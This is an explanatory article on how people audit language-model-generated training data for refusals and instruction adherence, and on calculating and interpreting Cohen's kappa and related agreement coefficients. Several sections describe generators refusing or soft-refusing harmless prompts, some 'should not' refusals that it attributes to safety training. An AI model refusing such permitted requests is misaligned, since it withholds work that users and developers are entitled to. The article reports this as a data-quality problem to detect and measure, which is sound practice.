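# Human checking of training data written by language models: refusals, instruction adherence and Cohen's kappa

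## What an audit of generated training data checks

Developers first train a large language model on a very large body of text, then on a smaller set of examples that show how to respond to requests. A typical example pairs an instruction, such as "Summarise this email in two sentences", with a response that carries it out. People used to write most of these pairs, but now another language model often writes the instructions, the responses or both. The result is called synthetic training data, and the model that writes it is called the generator.

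Developers use generated training data partly because it is cheaper. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of a machine-made example of a helpful conversation at about one cent and that of a human-labelled one at $1.30. Another reason is that human text may run out. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a projection in which developers use up all public human text around 2028.

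Developers can't read all the text that models generate, so they audit it before training. They check whether the responses do what the prompts asked (instruction adherence) and whether any are refusals. They usually search automatically for refusal phrases, have several people label a sample, and measure how well those people agreed, commonly with Cohen's kappa. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

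### How a generator writes the data

Self-Instruct, a widely used method, starts from a small set of human-written instructions. As van Duijn and colleagues describe it, the developer repeatedly shows these to a model and asks it for new tasks, with inputs and outputs. In a variant, Banerjee and colleagues drew a persona at random from a public collection and told the generator to write the opening message that such a person would send to an AI assistant. They included a sample conversation in the prompt as a style guide and told the generator to pick a different topic. They then used further prompts to produce the rest of the conversation one turn at a time, ending in two candidate responses.

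A generated example should satisfy both the developer's request to the generator and the prompt that the generator writes, but it can satisfy one and fail the other. If the developer requests a difficult algebra problem and the generator writes an easy one and solves it correctly, the response is fine but the example doesn't meet the developer's request. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) uses a checking prompt that requires one verdict on whether the example is correct for its task and another on whether it follows the generation request. Only examples that pass both enter the training set.

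### What goes wrong

A generator could fail in several ways on this invented prompt: "In one sentence, name three uses for vinegar that have nothing to do with food."

| Failure | Invented response |
|---|---|
| Refusal | "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." |
| Soft refusal | "Vinegar is a very versatile product, and a good household guide will have plenty of ideas." |
| Partial refusal | "Vinegar can descale a kettle, but I can't advise on other household uses." |
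| Ignored constraint | "Vinegar can clean windows, descale a kettle and dress a salad." |
| Preamble | "Certainly! Here is a sentence about vinegar: it can clean windows, descale a kettle and kill weeds." |
| Disclaimer | "As an AI I have never cleaned anything, but vinegar can clean windows, descale a kettle and kill weeds." |

Preambles are hard to prevent through instructions alone. Banerjee and colleagues told their generator to output only the raw text of a forum post and never to open with a phrase like "Certainly! Here's a post", but it kept doing so, and they had to remove the openings afterwards. Leftover preambles matter because, as van Duijn and colleagues warn, models readily pick up the quirks of the generator that wrote their training data.

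Published definitions differ on where a disclaimer becomes a refusal. von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, count a response as a refusal if it declines all or part of the instruction. Glass and Miron (2026), in *CompOrca*, sort responses by whether they deliver the requested content. Their compliance category includes a warning followed by a real attempt, a confident wrong answer, and a response that declines a small part of the task but delivers the substance. Noncompliance includes sending the user to a professional instead of answering and, in most cases, stating that the passage does not contain the answer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, put partial compliance in a separate category. They also judge a response by what it does, because models sometimes declare a refusal and then answer anyway.

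Two careful teams could therefore count the same rows and report different numbers of refusals. A count means little without the definition behind it.

### "Cannot" and "should not"

von Recum and colleagues divide refusals by their grounds. In a "cannot" refusal the model lacks an ability or a piece of information. Asked "What breed is the dog in my photo?" when no photo is attached, a model might reply, "I don't see a photo, so I can't tell." In a "should not" refusal the obstacle is safety, law or policy. Asked for a message that would trick a pensioner into revealing a bank password, a model might reply, "I won't help deceive someone out of their money."

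The groups overlap, because a text-only model asked for an explicit image can decline both because it can't make images and because the content is explicit. Li and colleagues classify refusals by the reason the response gives: the model is unable to comply, the system's rules forbid it, or the act is wrong. They use a further category for responses that give no reason.

The distinction between "cannot" and "should not" refusals mostly helps an auditor find the cause. A "cannot" refusal often results from a broken prompt, such as one that mentions an attachment the generator never received, and a new response to the same prompt will probably fail too. A "should not" refusal of a harmless prompt is more likely to result from the generator's own safety training.

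Some datasets contain refusals on purpose. Safety-tuning data teaches models to decline harmful requests, and *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that in one such dataset, most of the examples that contained a refusal stated it first and then gave a reason. "Cannot" refusals can be deliberate too. For *When2Call*, Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) built 6,000 training examples to teach models when to call a software tool. In 2,000 of them, the right response is to say that the available tools cannot answer the question. The researchers made these examples by giving the generator a tool description and asking for a related question that the tool could not handle. An auditor who deleted every refusal from that set would remove the third of it that teaches models to say when their tools cannot answer a question.

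An unwanted refusal is a refusal of a prompt that the dataset's designer wanted answered. An auditor can't tell from the wording alone which refusals are unwanted. Von Recum and colleagues separate whether a response refused from whether it should have, and leave the second question aside because the answer depends on ethics, culture and law. An auditor has to answer that question, at least for the dataset being audited, before counting anything.

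### The audit, step by step

A developer might have 10,000 generated responses to everyday requests, each of which includes at least one constraint, such as a word limit or a format. The prompts are harmless and complete, so every refusal is unwanted. In this example, 300 of the responses are refusals, but the developer does not know this and uses the audit to find out.

The developer first screens all 10,000 rows with regular expressions, which automatically find patterns such as "I cannot help" or "as an AI language model". This takes very little compute, but it can flag valid responses and miss refusals. A polite note turning down a wedding invitation may contain "I'm sorry, but I can't", and a soft refusal may contain none of the phrases in the search.

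Three terms describe how such a search performs. Take a batch of 100 responses that includes 10 refusals. The prevalence of refusals, meaning their share of all items, is 10%. Suppose the search flags 8 responses and 6 of those are real refusals. Its precision is the share of flagged items that are real, 6 out of 8, or 75%. Its recall is the share of real refusals that it flagged, 6 out of 10, or 60%. Nobody can work out these figures without knowing which responses really are refusals, and for that the audit needs people. (Published detectors vary enormously on both measures.)

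**Sampling.** The developer next draws 400 rows at random from all 10,000. A sample of flagged rows alone would give the precision of the search but would contain none of the refusals it missed. When failures are rare, however, a random sample contains few of them. Glass and Miron used a language model as a judge to label OpenOrca, a public collection of 4.2 million instruction-response pairs. The judge made five passes over the whole collection, and all five agreed on noncompliance for only 1.28% of rows. A random sample of 450 would have contained about six of these. So they took 150 rows from each of three groups: rows that all five passes labelled compliant, rows that all five labelled noncompliant, and rows on which the passes disagreed. They then reweighted the results to the proportions of the full collection.

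Raters, the people who label the responses, need written rules for awkward cases. Glass and Miron, for example, count "not enough information" as compliance if the prompt lists it as a possible answer and as noncompliance otherwise. Li and colleagues refined their rules over three pilot rounds of 20 to 25 responses, discussing every disagreement and revising the rules after each round. In the example of the 10,000 responses, the rules require two labels per row, one for whether the response is a refusal and one for whether it meets every constraint.

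Two or more raters label the same rows without seeing each other's work. They should not see machine labels either, since a suggestion on the screen can bias them in the same direction. Von Recum and colleagues had one person check and correct a language model's proposed labels for 8,650 rows, which is quick. To measure agreement, they had four people label 501 rows without the suggestions. In the Glass and Miron study, one author labelled all 450 rows. A volunteer new to the project relabelled 150 of them after 15 minutes of coaching.

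The developer computes agreement on these unrevised labels. Li and colleagues did so before discussing any disputed cases. The order matters because raters who have resolved all their differences through discussion necessarily agree on every label.

**Settling disputes.** The raters wait until this point to resolve the rows on which they differ, giving each row one reference label that later tests treat as correct. They can discuss each case or vote. *DKL* (2026) had three experts grade each answer as correct, incorrect or resting on a faulty question. It used the majority grade and brought in a fourth expert when all three differed.

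Whether to repair, drop or regenerate a bad row depends on the failure. A preamble is easy to cut off. *Rephrasing the Web* (2024) describes an early rule that deleted the text before a colon or paragraph break in the first sentence if that text contained a giveaway phrase such as "Here's a paraphrase". If a row contained a giveaway phrase but the rule found nothing to cut, the whole row was dropped.

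Other rows need a person to check them. In *MER-Bench* (2026), annotators accepted, revised, rewrote or rejected a model's drafts, and 3,117 of 6,695 candidates were kept. Regeneration suits tasks that a program can check. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) allowed up to five attempts at each of 1,200 tasks, which left 1,119, and further checks reduced these to 912. Large losses are common. Banerjee and colleagues discarded roughly half of their raw output, though filters for length and repetition removed much of that.

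Labelling the sample repairs very little of the data. In the example, the raters have read 400 rows, and the developer has only an estimate for the other 9,600. If the estimated quality is poor, the remedy is to improve the search patterns or the generator's prompt and run the audit again.

### Error rate, reliability and validity

Audit reports often conflate error rate, reliability and validity. The error rate is the share of rows that are bad. Reliability is whether the raters give the same labels, which is what kappa measures. Validity is whether the labels are right. A good result on one of these does not guarantee a good result on the other two.

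Raters can agree perfectly and still be wrong. In an invented example, a dataset has 100 responses, of which 60 are refusals, 40 blunt and 20 soft. The written rules define a refusal as a response that says outright that it declines. Two raters follow the rules carefully, and each marks the same 40 responses as refusals and the other 60 as acceptable. Their kappa is a perfect 1, but both have missed 20 refusals because the rules don't cover soft ones. A report that gave only the kappa would make this dataset look excellent, even though most of its responses are refusals.

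In real audits, too, raters can be consistent and still be wrong. The two raters in the Glass and Miron study reached a kappa of 0.93, but both followed rules written by the first author, who also wrote the model judge's prompt. Glass and Miron therefore treat the figure only as evidence that the raters applied the definition consistently. In a sample of 150 rows that the model judge had called noncompliant on all five passes, the human rater found 20 that did comply. Repeating the check did not correct these errors because every pass used the same model, with the same biases. Banerjee and colleagues studied a judge that picked the better of two responses. Across 32 votes per pair, it agreed with its own majority about nine times in ten, but they caution that such consistency does not show that a judge reflects human preferences.

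A test of validity must use evidence that does not depend on the raters' shared assumptions. An expert who did not help write the rules could relabel some of the rows, including rows on which all the raters agreed. For some constraints, such as a 50-word limit, a program can check the response without relying on the raters' judgment.

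## How Cohen's kappa is calculated

In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen published "A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales", a paper on measuring how well two people agree when they sort the same items into categories. Observed agreement is the share of items to which both people gave the same label. Cohen thought this measure insufficient because people who label at random also agree on some items, and how often they do so depends on the task.

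Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, illustrate that raters who guess agree more often when there are fewer categories or when one label is much more common than the others. Raters who guess evenly between two categories will agree on half of the items, but with three categories they will agree on only a third. If two raters each pick the same label 95% of the time without reading anything, they will agree on about 90.5% of the items, so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than guessing.

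Cohen's method estimates how much agreement chance alone would produce and measures how far the raters' agreement exceeds it. Kilem Gwet's chapter *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings* quotes Cohen's description of kappa as "the proportion of agreement after chance agreement is removed from consideration".

### The formula and a worked example

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the chance agreement. The numerator is the raters' agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, since perfect agreement is 1.

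Suppose that raters A and B each label the same 200 responses as refusals or not.

| | B: refusal | B: not a refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: refusal** | 65 | 35 | 100 |
| **A: not a refusal** | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| **Total** | 70 | 130 | 200 |

They agree on 65 + 95 = 160 responses, so $p_o$ is 160/200, or 0.80.

Chance agreement comes from the totals. Rater A called 50% of the responses refusals and rater B called 35% refusals. Now imagine that someone shuffles each rater's labels and deals them back onto the 200 responses at random. A's "refusal" labels land on 100 responses, and 35% of those, or 35 responses, also get "refusal" from B. A's other labels land on the remaining 100, and 65% of those, or 65 responses, get "not a refusal" from B as well. The shuffled labels therefore match on about 100 of the 200 responses:

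$$p_e = (0.50 \times 0.35) + (0.50 \times 0.65) = 0.50$$

With more categories the method is the same: multiply the two raters' rates for each category and add up the products. Putting both figures into the formula gives

$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.60$$

The raters agreed on 60 more responses than would be expected with shuffled labels, out of a possible 100 more. If they had agreed on fewer than the 100 responses expected with shuffled labels, kappa would be negative.

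The table shows that 35 of the 40 disagreements are responses that only A called refusals, a pattern that kappa does not capture. A evidently has a broader idea of what a refusal is, and the auditor should look at those 35 first. In *Beyond kappa*, a review of agreement measures, Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999) likewise advise first comparing how often each rater used each label.

William Scott had proposed an earlier chance-corrected coefficient, pi, in 1955. It has the same formula as kappa but a different $p_e$, because Scott pooled the two raters' labels and used one set of rates for both. In the example, the pooled refusal rate is 42.5%, so chance agreement is 0.425² + 0.575², or about 0.511, and pi is 0.591. Cohen objected that this assumes that raters are equally inclined to use each category, so he used separate rates for each rater.

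It is safer to read $p_e$ as a baseline, the agreement that the same labels would get after shuffling, than as an estimate of guesswork. The word "chance" can mislead here, because a $p_e$ of 0.50 doesn't mean that the raters guessed on half of the responses. Gwet points out in *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings* that multiplying two raters' rates gives a probability of agreement only if their labels are statistically independent, and the labels of two competent raters who read the same text are closely related. The table doesn't show how many of the 160 agreements were lucky.

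### The margin of error

Another 200 responses from the same dataset would give a somewhat different kappa. A simple standard error for large samples is

$$SE = \frac{\sqrt{p_o(1 - p_o)/n}}{1 - p_e}$$

where $n$ is the number of items. In the example this is $\sqrt{0.80 \times 0.20/200}$ divided by 0.50, or about 0.057. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 0.49 to 0.71. That is a wide range for a sample of 200. It also covers only the luck of which responses entered the sample. Two other raters might score well outside it.

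The simple formula treats $p_e$ as a known constant, although it is estimated from the same 200 responses as $p_o$. Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt published a fuller formula in 1969 that allows for this. Here it gives a standard error of 0.054 and the same interval to two decimal places. Both formulas assume that the items are independent and that the sample is large enough for estimates of kappa to follow a bell curve.

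The bell curve is a poor fit when the sample is small or kappa is close to 1. If two raters agree on 49 of 50 responses and $p_e$ is 0.50, kappa is 0.96 and the simple interval extends to 1.04, even though kappa cannot exceed 1.

A bootstrap avoids that problem. *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* (Zapf, Castell and colleagues, 2016) describes the procedure. The analyst draws 200 responses at random from the 200 in the sample, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each response keeps the labels from all its raters. The analyst computes the coefficient for this new sample, repeats the process about 1,000 times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

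Zapf and colleagues compared bootstrap intervals with formula-based ones in 81 simulated settings, with 3 to 10 raters and 50 to 200 items. The bootstrap intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time. The formula-based intervals contained it much less often, even with samples of up to 1,000 items. These results may not apply to the formulas above, because the study tested Fleiss' kappa, a coefficient for several raters, with a standard error meant only for checking whether agreement is better than chance. Zapf and colleagues cite an earlier simulation study of two raters and two categories that also recommended the bootstrap.

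A bootstrap can't supply information that the sample lacks. If two raters never disagreed in 50 responses, no resample will contain a disagreement, and the interval will run from 1 to 1. The resampling method also matters. Klaus Krippendorff proposed a different method for his coefficient alpha, and a macro for the statistics packages SPSS and SAS uses it. When Zapf and colleagues tried it on samples of 100 items, its 95% intervals typically contained the true value only about 60% of the time.

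### Three or more raters

Cohen's kappa compares two raters. Audits with more raters use one of three methods.

The most direct method for more than two raters is to compute kappa for each pair and average the results. Suppose a third rater, C, labels the same 200 responses and calls 80 of them refusals. A and C agree on 170 responses, and so do B and C. Kappa is 0.60 for A and B, 0.70 for A and C, and 0.68 for B and C, and the average is 0.66. The separate figures can reveal a rater who interprets the rules differently from the others.

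Fleiss' kappa, which Joseph Fleiss introduced in 1971, gives a single figure for the whole group of raters. Its observed agreement is the share of rater pairs that agree on an item, averaged over all items. If only two of three raters call a response a refusal, one of the three pairs agrees, so that response scores 1/3. It calculates chance agreement from all the raters' labels pooled together, as Scott did. Raters A, B and C gave 250 "refusal" labels out of 600, or 41.7%, so $p_e$ is 0.417² + 0.583², or 0.514. Observed agreement is 0.833, so Fleiss' kappa is 0.657.

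Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's coefficient, not Cohen's. Artstein and Poesio trace much confusion to that name. Many papers that claim to extend Cohen's kappa to several raters report Fleiss' kappa instead.

The pooled rates do have the practical advantage that they can be used when the raters change from item to item. In the study that prompted Fleiss' work, each of 30 patients was diagnosed by six psychiatrists from a pool of 43, and the six changed from patient to patient. Labelling projects that send each response to whichever workers are free have the same structure. Two workers usually have few responses in common, which leaves too little data to calculate a reliable kappa for each pair.

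Krippendorff's alpha counts disagreements instead of agreements:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement. $D_e$ is the disagreement expected from drawing two labels at random from all the labels, without putting the first one back. This corrects for small samples and has little effect with 600 labels. Alpha for A, B and C is 0.658.

| Coefficient | Source of chance agreement | Treatment of missing labels | Raters A, B and C |
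|---|---|---|---|
| Average pairwise kappa | Each rater's own label rates | Each pair uses the items that both labelled | 0.660 |
| Fleiss' kappa | Pooled rates of all raters | Drops any item without a full set of labels | 0.657 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Pooled labels, drawn without replacement | Keeps every item with at least two labels | 0.658 |

The figures are so close because the labels are complete and the three raters use "refusal" at similar rates. The figures differ more when the raters' rates differ. Suppose one rater calls 60 of 100 responses refusals, and another calls 20 of those 60 refusals and none of the other 40. The two raters agree on 60 responses. Cohen's kappa is 0.29, but Fleiss' kappa and alpha are both 0.17. Fleiss' kappa and alpha are lower because they pool the two raters' rates, which raises the chance agreement from 0.44 to 0.52.

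Both answers are valid. Artstein and Poesio explain that Cohen's method estimates how often these particular raters would agree by chance, whereas pooling estimates how often any two raters would. An auditor usually wants to know whether other people, given the same rules, would produce the same labels, which is a reason to prefer a pooled coefficient. Stating in the report which coefficient was used matters more, though.

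Alpha and Cohen's kappa can differ even when two raters label everything. For the table of raters A and B, kappa is 0.600 and alpha is 0.592. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures for language research, mistakenly states that the two are mathematically equivalent in this case. Artstein and Poesio show algebraically that alpha approaches Scott's pi as the sample grows.

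**Missing labels.** A small dataset in Krippendorff (2011), *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, shows how much the treatment of missing labels can matter. Four observers sort 12 items into five categories, but 7 of the 48 labels are missing. Alpha drops only the one item with a single label, because there is no other label to compare it with. It weights the other items so that each remaining label counts once, which gives 0.743. Fleiss' kappa can use only the eight items that all four observers labelled, which gives 0.64. This excludes three more items, even though the observers who labelled them agreed completely.

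Zapf and colleagues tested this more systematically by deleting labels at random from simulated data. With 10% of labels missing, both coefficients remained accurate. With half missing, alpha stayed within 1% of the true value, while Fleiss' kappa was more than 20% off in all three settings they tried. Much of this difference arises because so few items keep all their labels. If five raters each skip half of the items at random, only about three items in 100 keep all five labels.

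Alpha's good result depends on labels being missing at random. Raters who skip responses tend to skip the hard ones, such as a reply that partly refuses and partly helps. Agreement on the labeled responses will then be higher than it would be on the whole sample, and no coefficient can correct for the missing labels.

Reporting several measures of agreement together takes little extra work. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), a study of language models as safety judges, reports alpha for the whole group, Cohen's kappa for every pair and the plain percentage of agreement. It includes the percentage because alpha and kappa are hard to interpret when nearly all labels are the same.

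### Graded ratings

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as equally serious. That suits a yes-or-no question about refusals, but instruction adherence often comes in grades. If the grades are "fails", "partly meets" and "fully meets", a dispute between "partly" and "fully" is milder than one between "fails" and "fully". In 1968 Cohen introduced weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses:

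$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{weighted observed disagreement}}{\text{weighted chance disagreement}}$$

Linear weights are proportional to the distance between grades. On a three-level scale, a gap of one level counts as 0.5 and a gap of two levels as 1. Quadratic weights are proportional to the square of the distance, so a gap of one level counts as 0.25 and a gap of two levels still counts as 1.

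The choice can change the result considerably. For example, two pairs of raters might each grade 100 responses and agree on 60 of them. Each of the four raters grades 30 responses as "fails", 40 as "partly meets" and 30 as "fully meets". In the close pair, all 40 disagreements are one level apart, while in the distant pair, 20 are one level apart and 20 are two levels apart.

Given the label rates, labels would differ by chance by one level on 48% of responses and by two levels on 18%. With linear weights, the chance disagreement is 0.48 × 0.5 + 0.18 × 1 = 0.42. The close pair's observed disagreement is 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.20, so its weighted kappa is 1 − 0.20/0.42 ≈ 0.52. The other figures are calculated the same way.

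| Weights | Close pair | Distant pair |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary kappa) | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Linear | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Quadratic | 0.67 | 0.17 |

Ordinary kappa gives the pairs the same score. Quadratic weights produce the largest difference between their scores, because they penalize one-level gaps only slightly. A reader who saw only "weighted kappa = 0.67" might think the close pair agreed far more often than it did, so a report should also state the weights and the plain agreement. Analysts should choose the weights before seeing the labels, since otherwise they could try several sets and keep the one that gives the highest kappa.

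Alpha handles grades in a similar way, through a rule for the distance between two labels. Using the same labels from the 12-item dataset each time, Krippendorff gets an alpha of 0.743 when he treats the categories as unordered names, 0.815 when he treats them as ranks, and 0.849 when he treats them as evenly spaced numbers.

Weighted kappa requires categories that have an order. "Refuses", "partly complies" and "complies" have one, but "cannot" and "should not" refusals don't, because neither is a milder form of the other. Weighted kappa can also need a lot of data. Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues cite simulations in which a trustworthy confidence interval required about 16 times as many items as the square of the number of levels, or 144 items for three levels and 400 for five.

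### What the calculation assumes

Each rater must put each item into exactly one category, and the categories must stay the same throughout. A response can be a partial refusal and also break a word limit, so a single list containing both labels would force raters to choose between them. Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters*, discuss the usual workaround, which is to treat each label as a separate yes-or-no question with its own kappa. They warn against simply averaging these kappas, because when nobody uses a label, chance agreement is 1 and the formula divides by zero, leaving kappa undefined. Averaging $p_o$ and $p_e$ across the labels, then applying the formula once, avoids this problem.

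Merging categories after labelling also changes kappa. If the close pair's three grades become two, "fails" and everything else, ordinary kappa can rise from 0.39 to 0.52 without anyone relabelling a response. An analyst who merges grades should therefore report the merge and whether it was planned before labelling began.

The raters must work separately, as in the audit described earlier. In *Intercoder agreement with ATLAS.ti*, a guide for users of a text-analysis program, Krippendorff requires that coders not communicate about the coding at all.

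Suppose raters A and B discuss their 40 disagreements before anyone computes kappa, and A accepts B's label on 30 of the 35 responses that only A had called refusals. They now agree on 190 of 200 responses, and kappa rises from 0.60 to 0.89. The revised labels may well be better, but the rules haven't improved, and a new rater who had only the rules would face the same ambiguities that divided A and B. For this reason, Third Bit's *Coding Schemes and Inter-Rater Reliability*, a teaching resource, calls kappa on negotiated labels meaningless as a measure of reliability.

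The standard error of kappa assumes that the items are independent. Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues give a medical example in which two doctors examine both eyes of each patient. A patient's two eyes tend to be similar, so treating the eyes of 100 patients as 200 independent items makes the confidence interval too narrow.

The same thing happens when an auditor samples many responses to one prompt. If a prompt about medication draws ten similar vague replies, raters who disagree about one will probably disagree about most of them. Suppose the 200 responses in the worked example came from only 20 prompts, with ten responses each, and that agreement was correlated at 0.3 between responses to the same prompt. A standard correction for clustered samples would multiply the variance by 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7. The 200 responses would then carry about as much information as 54 independent ones, and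 the interval would widen from 0.49–0.71 to roughly 0.39–0.81.

Sampling one response per prompt prevents the problem. If the sample already contains several responses per prompt, the auditor can bootstrap whole prompts instead of single responses, so that each resample includes all of a prompt's responses or none of them. With only 20 prompts, the resulting interval will still be rough, and labelling more responses to the same prompts will do little to improve it.

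## How kappa values are interpreted, and when they mislead

To decide whether a kappa is good enough, many researchers use a scale that labels ranges of kappa with words such as "moderate" or "substantial". Different scales can give the same kappa different labels, and they don't account for how common refusals are in the sample. Two raters who agree on 98% of responses can have a kappa of 0.96 if half the responses are refusals, and 0.49 if only a few are.

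### The verbal scales

*The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977) introduced the best-known scale for interpreting kappa while discussing a single example. Two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, had sorted 218 patients into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or absent. They chose the same class for 43% of the Winnipeg patients and 48% of the New Orleans patients, giving kappas of 0.21 and 0.30. To describe such results consistently, Landis and Koch gave names to ranges of kappa. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for that one example. Even in this example, the label is uncertain. The Winnipeg kappa, 0.208 before rounding, is almost on the line between "slight" and "fair", and its 95% interval runs from about 0.10 to 0.32.

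Other authors set different cut-offs. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013) lists the scales of the statisticians Douglas Altman and Joseph Fleiss beside that of Landis and Koch. McHugh proposed stricter labels in 2012, with clinical laboratories in mind. Krippendorff set cut-offs for his own coefficient, alpha, and researchers often apply them to kappa as well.

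| Scale | Divisions | Verdict on 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Landis and Koch | Below 0 poor; 0–0.20 slight; 0.21–0.40 fair; 0.41–0.60 moderate; 0.61–0.80 substantial; 0.81–1 almost perfect | Substantial |
| Altman | Up to 0.20 poor; 0.21–0.40 fair; 0.41–0.60 moderate; 0.61–0.80 good; 0.81–1 very good | Good |
| Fleiss | Below 0.40 poor; 0.40–0.75 intermediate to good; above 0.75 excellent | Intermediate to good |
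| McHugh | Up to 0.20 none; 0.21–0.39 minimal; 0.40–0.59 weak; 0.60–0.79 moderate; 0.80–0.90 strong; above 0.90 almost perfect | Moderate |
| Krippendorff (for alpha) | Below 0.667 unreliable; 0.667–0.80 tentative conclusions only; above 0.80 reliable | Unreliable |

A kappa of 0.78 is excellent on Fleiss's scale, moderate on McHugh's, and good enough only for tentative conclusions on Krippendorff's. An author who chooses the scale after seeing the kappa can therefore pick the one that describes the result most favorably.

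*Evaluating inter-rater reliability* relays McHugh's argument for stricter labels, that it is misleading to call 61% agreement "substantial" when 40% of a laboratory's results would be wrong. The concern about consequences is reasonable, but the 61% is a kappa value read as a percentage of agreement. In the worked example in the previous section, a kappa of 0.60 went with 80% agreement. Disagreement is also not the same as error, because when two raters disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong.

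The scales also ignore sample size. *Benchmarking Inter-Rater Reliability Coefficients*, a handbook chapter, notes that a coefficient of 0.50 from two raters, two categories and ten items is not statistically distinguishable from 0. It recommends starting at the top of the scale and moving down until there is at least a 95% probability that the true value lies in that band or a higher one. Under this rule, an imprecise estimate gets a lower label than a precise one with the same value.

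Bland, in *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, prefers Altman's wording because "almost perfect" sounds too good to be true. He adds that what counts as good agreement depends on how the ratings will be used, which a general scale can't account for.

### Why kappa falls when refusals are rare

Suppose two raters label the same two samples of 200 responses. In the rare-refusal sample, each rater flags 4 responses as refusals, with 2 in common. In the balanced sample, each flags 100, with 98 in common. The raters therefore disagree on four responses in each sample.

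| | Rare-refusal sample | Balanced sample |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters: refusal | 2 | 98 |
| Only rater A: refusal | 2 | 2 |
| Only rater B: refusal | 2 | 2 |
| Neither: refusal | 194 | 98 |
| Observed agreement | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Chance agreement | 0.961 | 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| 95% interval | about 0 to 0.98 | 0.92 to 1.00 |

In the balanced sample, shuffled labels would match on 100 responses, leaving room for 100 more matches, and the raters achieved 96 of them. In the rare-refusal sample, nearly every label is "not a refusal", so shuffled labels would match on about 192 responses. That leaves room for about eight more matches, and the raters achieved about four.

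A single label can change how kappa is interpreted here. If A had also flagged one of the two responses that only B flagged, kappa would have been 0.66 instead of 0.49, which is "substantial" rather than "moderate" on the Landis and Koch scale. Under the handbook chapter's 95% rule, the original 0.49 counts only as "slight". The interval is also rough, because Bland advises using the simple formula only when there are more than about five disagreements.

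Statisticians call this the prevalence effect. Bland gives a formula for it under a simple model in which two raters make independent errors and each has the same probability $q$ of labelling any item correctly. If $p$ is the true prevalence, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p(1-p)}{\dfrac{q(1-q)}{(2q-1)^2} + p(1-p)}$$

Two raters who are each right 95% of the time will agree on 90.5% of items, however common refusals are. With that same accuracy, their kappa is 0.81 when half the responses are refusals, 0.61 when 10% are, and 0.33 when 3% are, as in the earlier example of 10,000 responses with 300 refusals.

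### When one rater flags more than the other

Kappa also depends on how much the raters' flagging rates differ, which statisticians call the bias effect. Gwet (2002), in *Inter-Rater Reliability*, illustrates it with two pairs of raters, each pair agreeing on 60 of 100 items. Put in terms of refusals, one rater in the first pair flags 60 responses and the other flags 70, with 45 in common, and their kappa is 0.13. In the second pair, the raters flag 60 and 30, with 25 in common, and their kappa is higher, at 0.26, even though their flagging rates differ more.

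The result is defensible, although Gwet treats it as a defect. By chance, the similar pair would have 42 flags in common, so the 45 they share are weak evidence of real agreement. The dissimilar pair would have 18 in common by chance, but they share 25. Those 25 are also most of the 30 responses that the pair's stricter rater flagged. These two raters seem to recognise many of the same refusals but use different thresholds, which a clearer rule might fix.

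### When kappa is zero or undefined

If one rater never uses the refusal label and the other sometimes does, kappa is exactly 0. Suppose A flags none of 200 responses as refusals and B flags one. They agree on 199, but they would also agree on 199 if B's labels were shuffled among the responses, since all of A's labels are the same. Observed agreement therefore equals chance agreement, so the numerator of kappa is 0. If neither rater flags anything, kappa is undefined.

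Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026) report both cases in *ragR*. Their software retrieves passages from a document, has a language model answer questions from them, and has a model judge grade the results. To test the judge, they had two people independently assess the same material. In an experiment on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, one person decided that the retrieved passages supported all 30 statements in the reference answers, and the other decided that they supported 29. Agreement was 96.7% and kappa was 0. In experiments on two other texts, both people rated all 30 answers fully relevant, so kappa was undefined.

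The *Alice* experiment also shows how abruptly kappa can change. When the two people rated the relevance of its 30 answers, they again disagreed only once, but this time weighted kappa was 0.79 because each of them had marked down at least one answer.

Neither a zero of this kind nor complete agreement on a single label shows how good the raters are. A sample with no refusals, for example, cannot show whether the raters would recognise one. Some authors still report a perfect kappa when every rating is the same. In 10 of the 48 comparisons that Wongpakaran and colleagues made, neither rater found any patient with the disorder, and the published table lists a kappa of 1.00 for each. Leaving those ten out lowers the average kappa from 0.82 to 0.77. *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist* handles the problem better by leaving kappa blank for five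 items on which all eight raters agreed throughout.

### Proposed remedies

Statisticians have proposed several measures to report alongside kappa or instead of it. The table below applies them to the two samples above and to a third, in which the two raters each flag 4 of 200 responses but never the same one.

| Measure | Rare refusals, 2 in common | Rare refusals, none in common | Balanced sample |
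|---|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.49 | −0.02 | 0.96 |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
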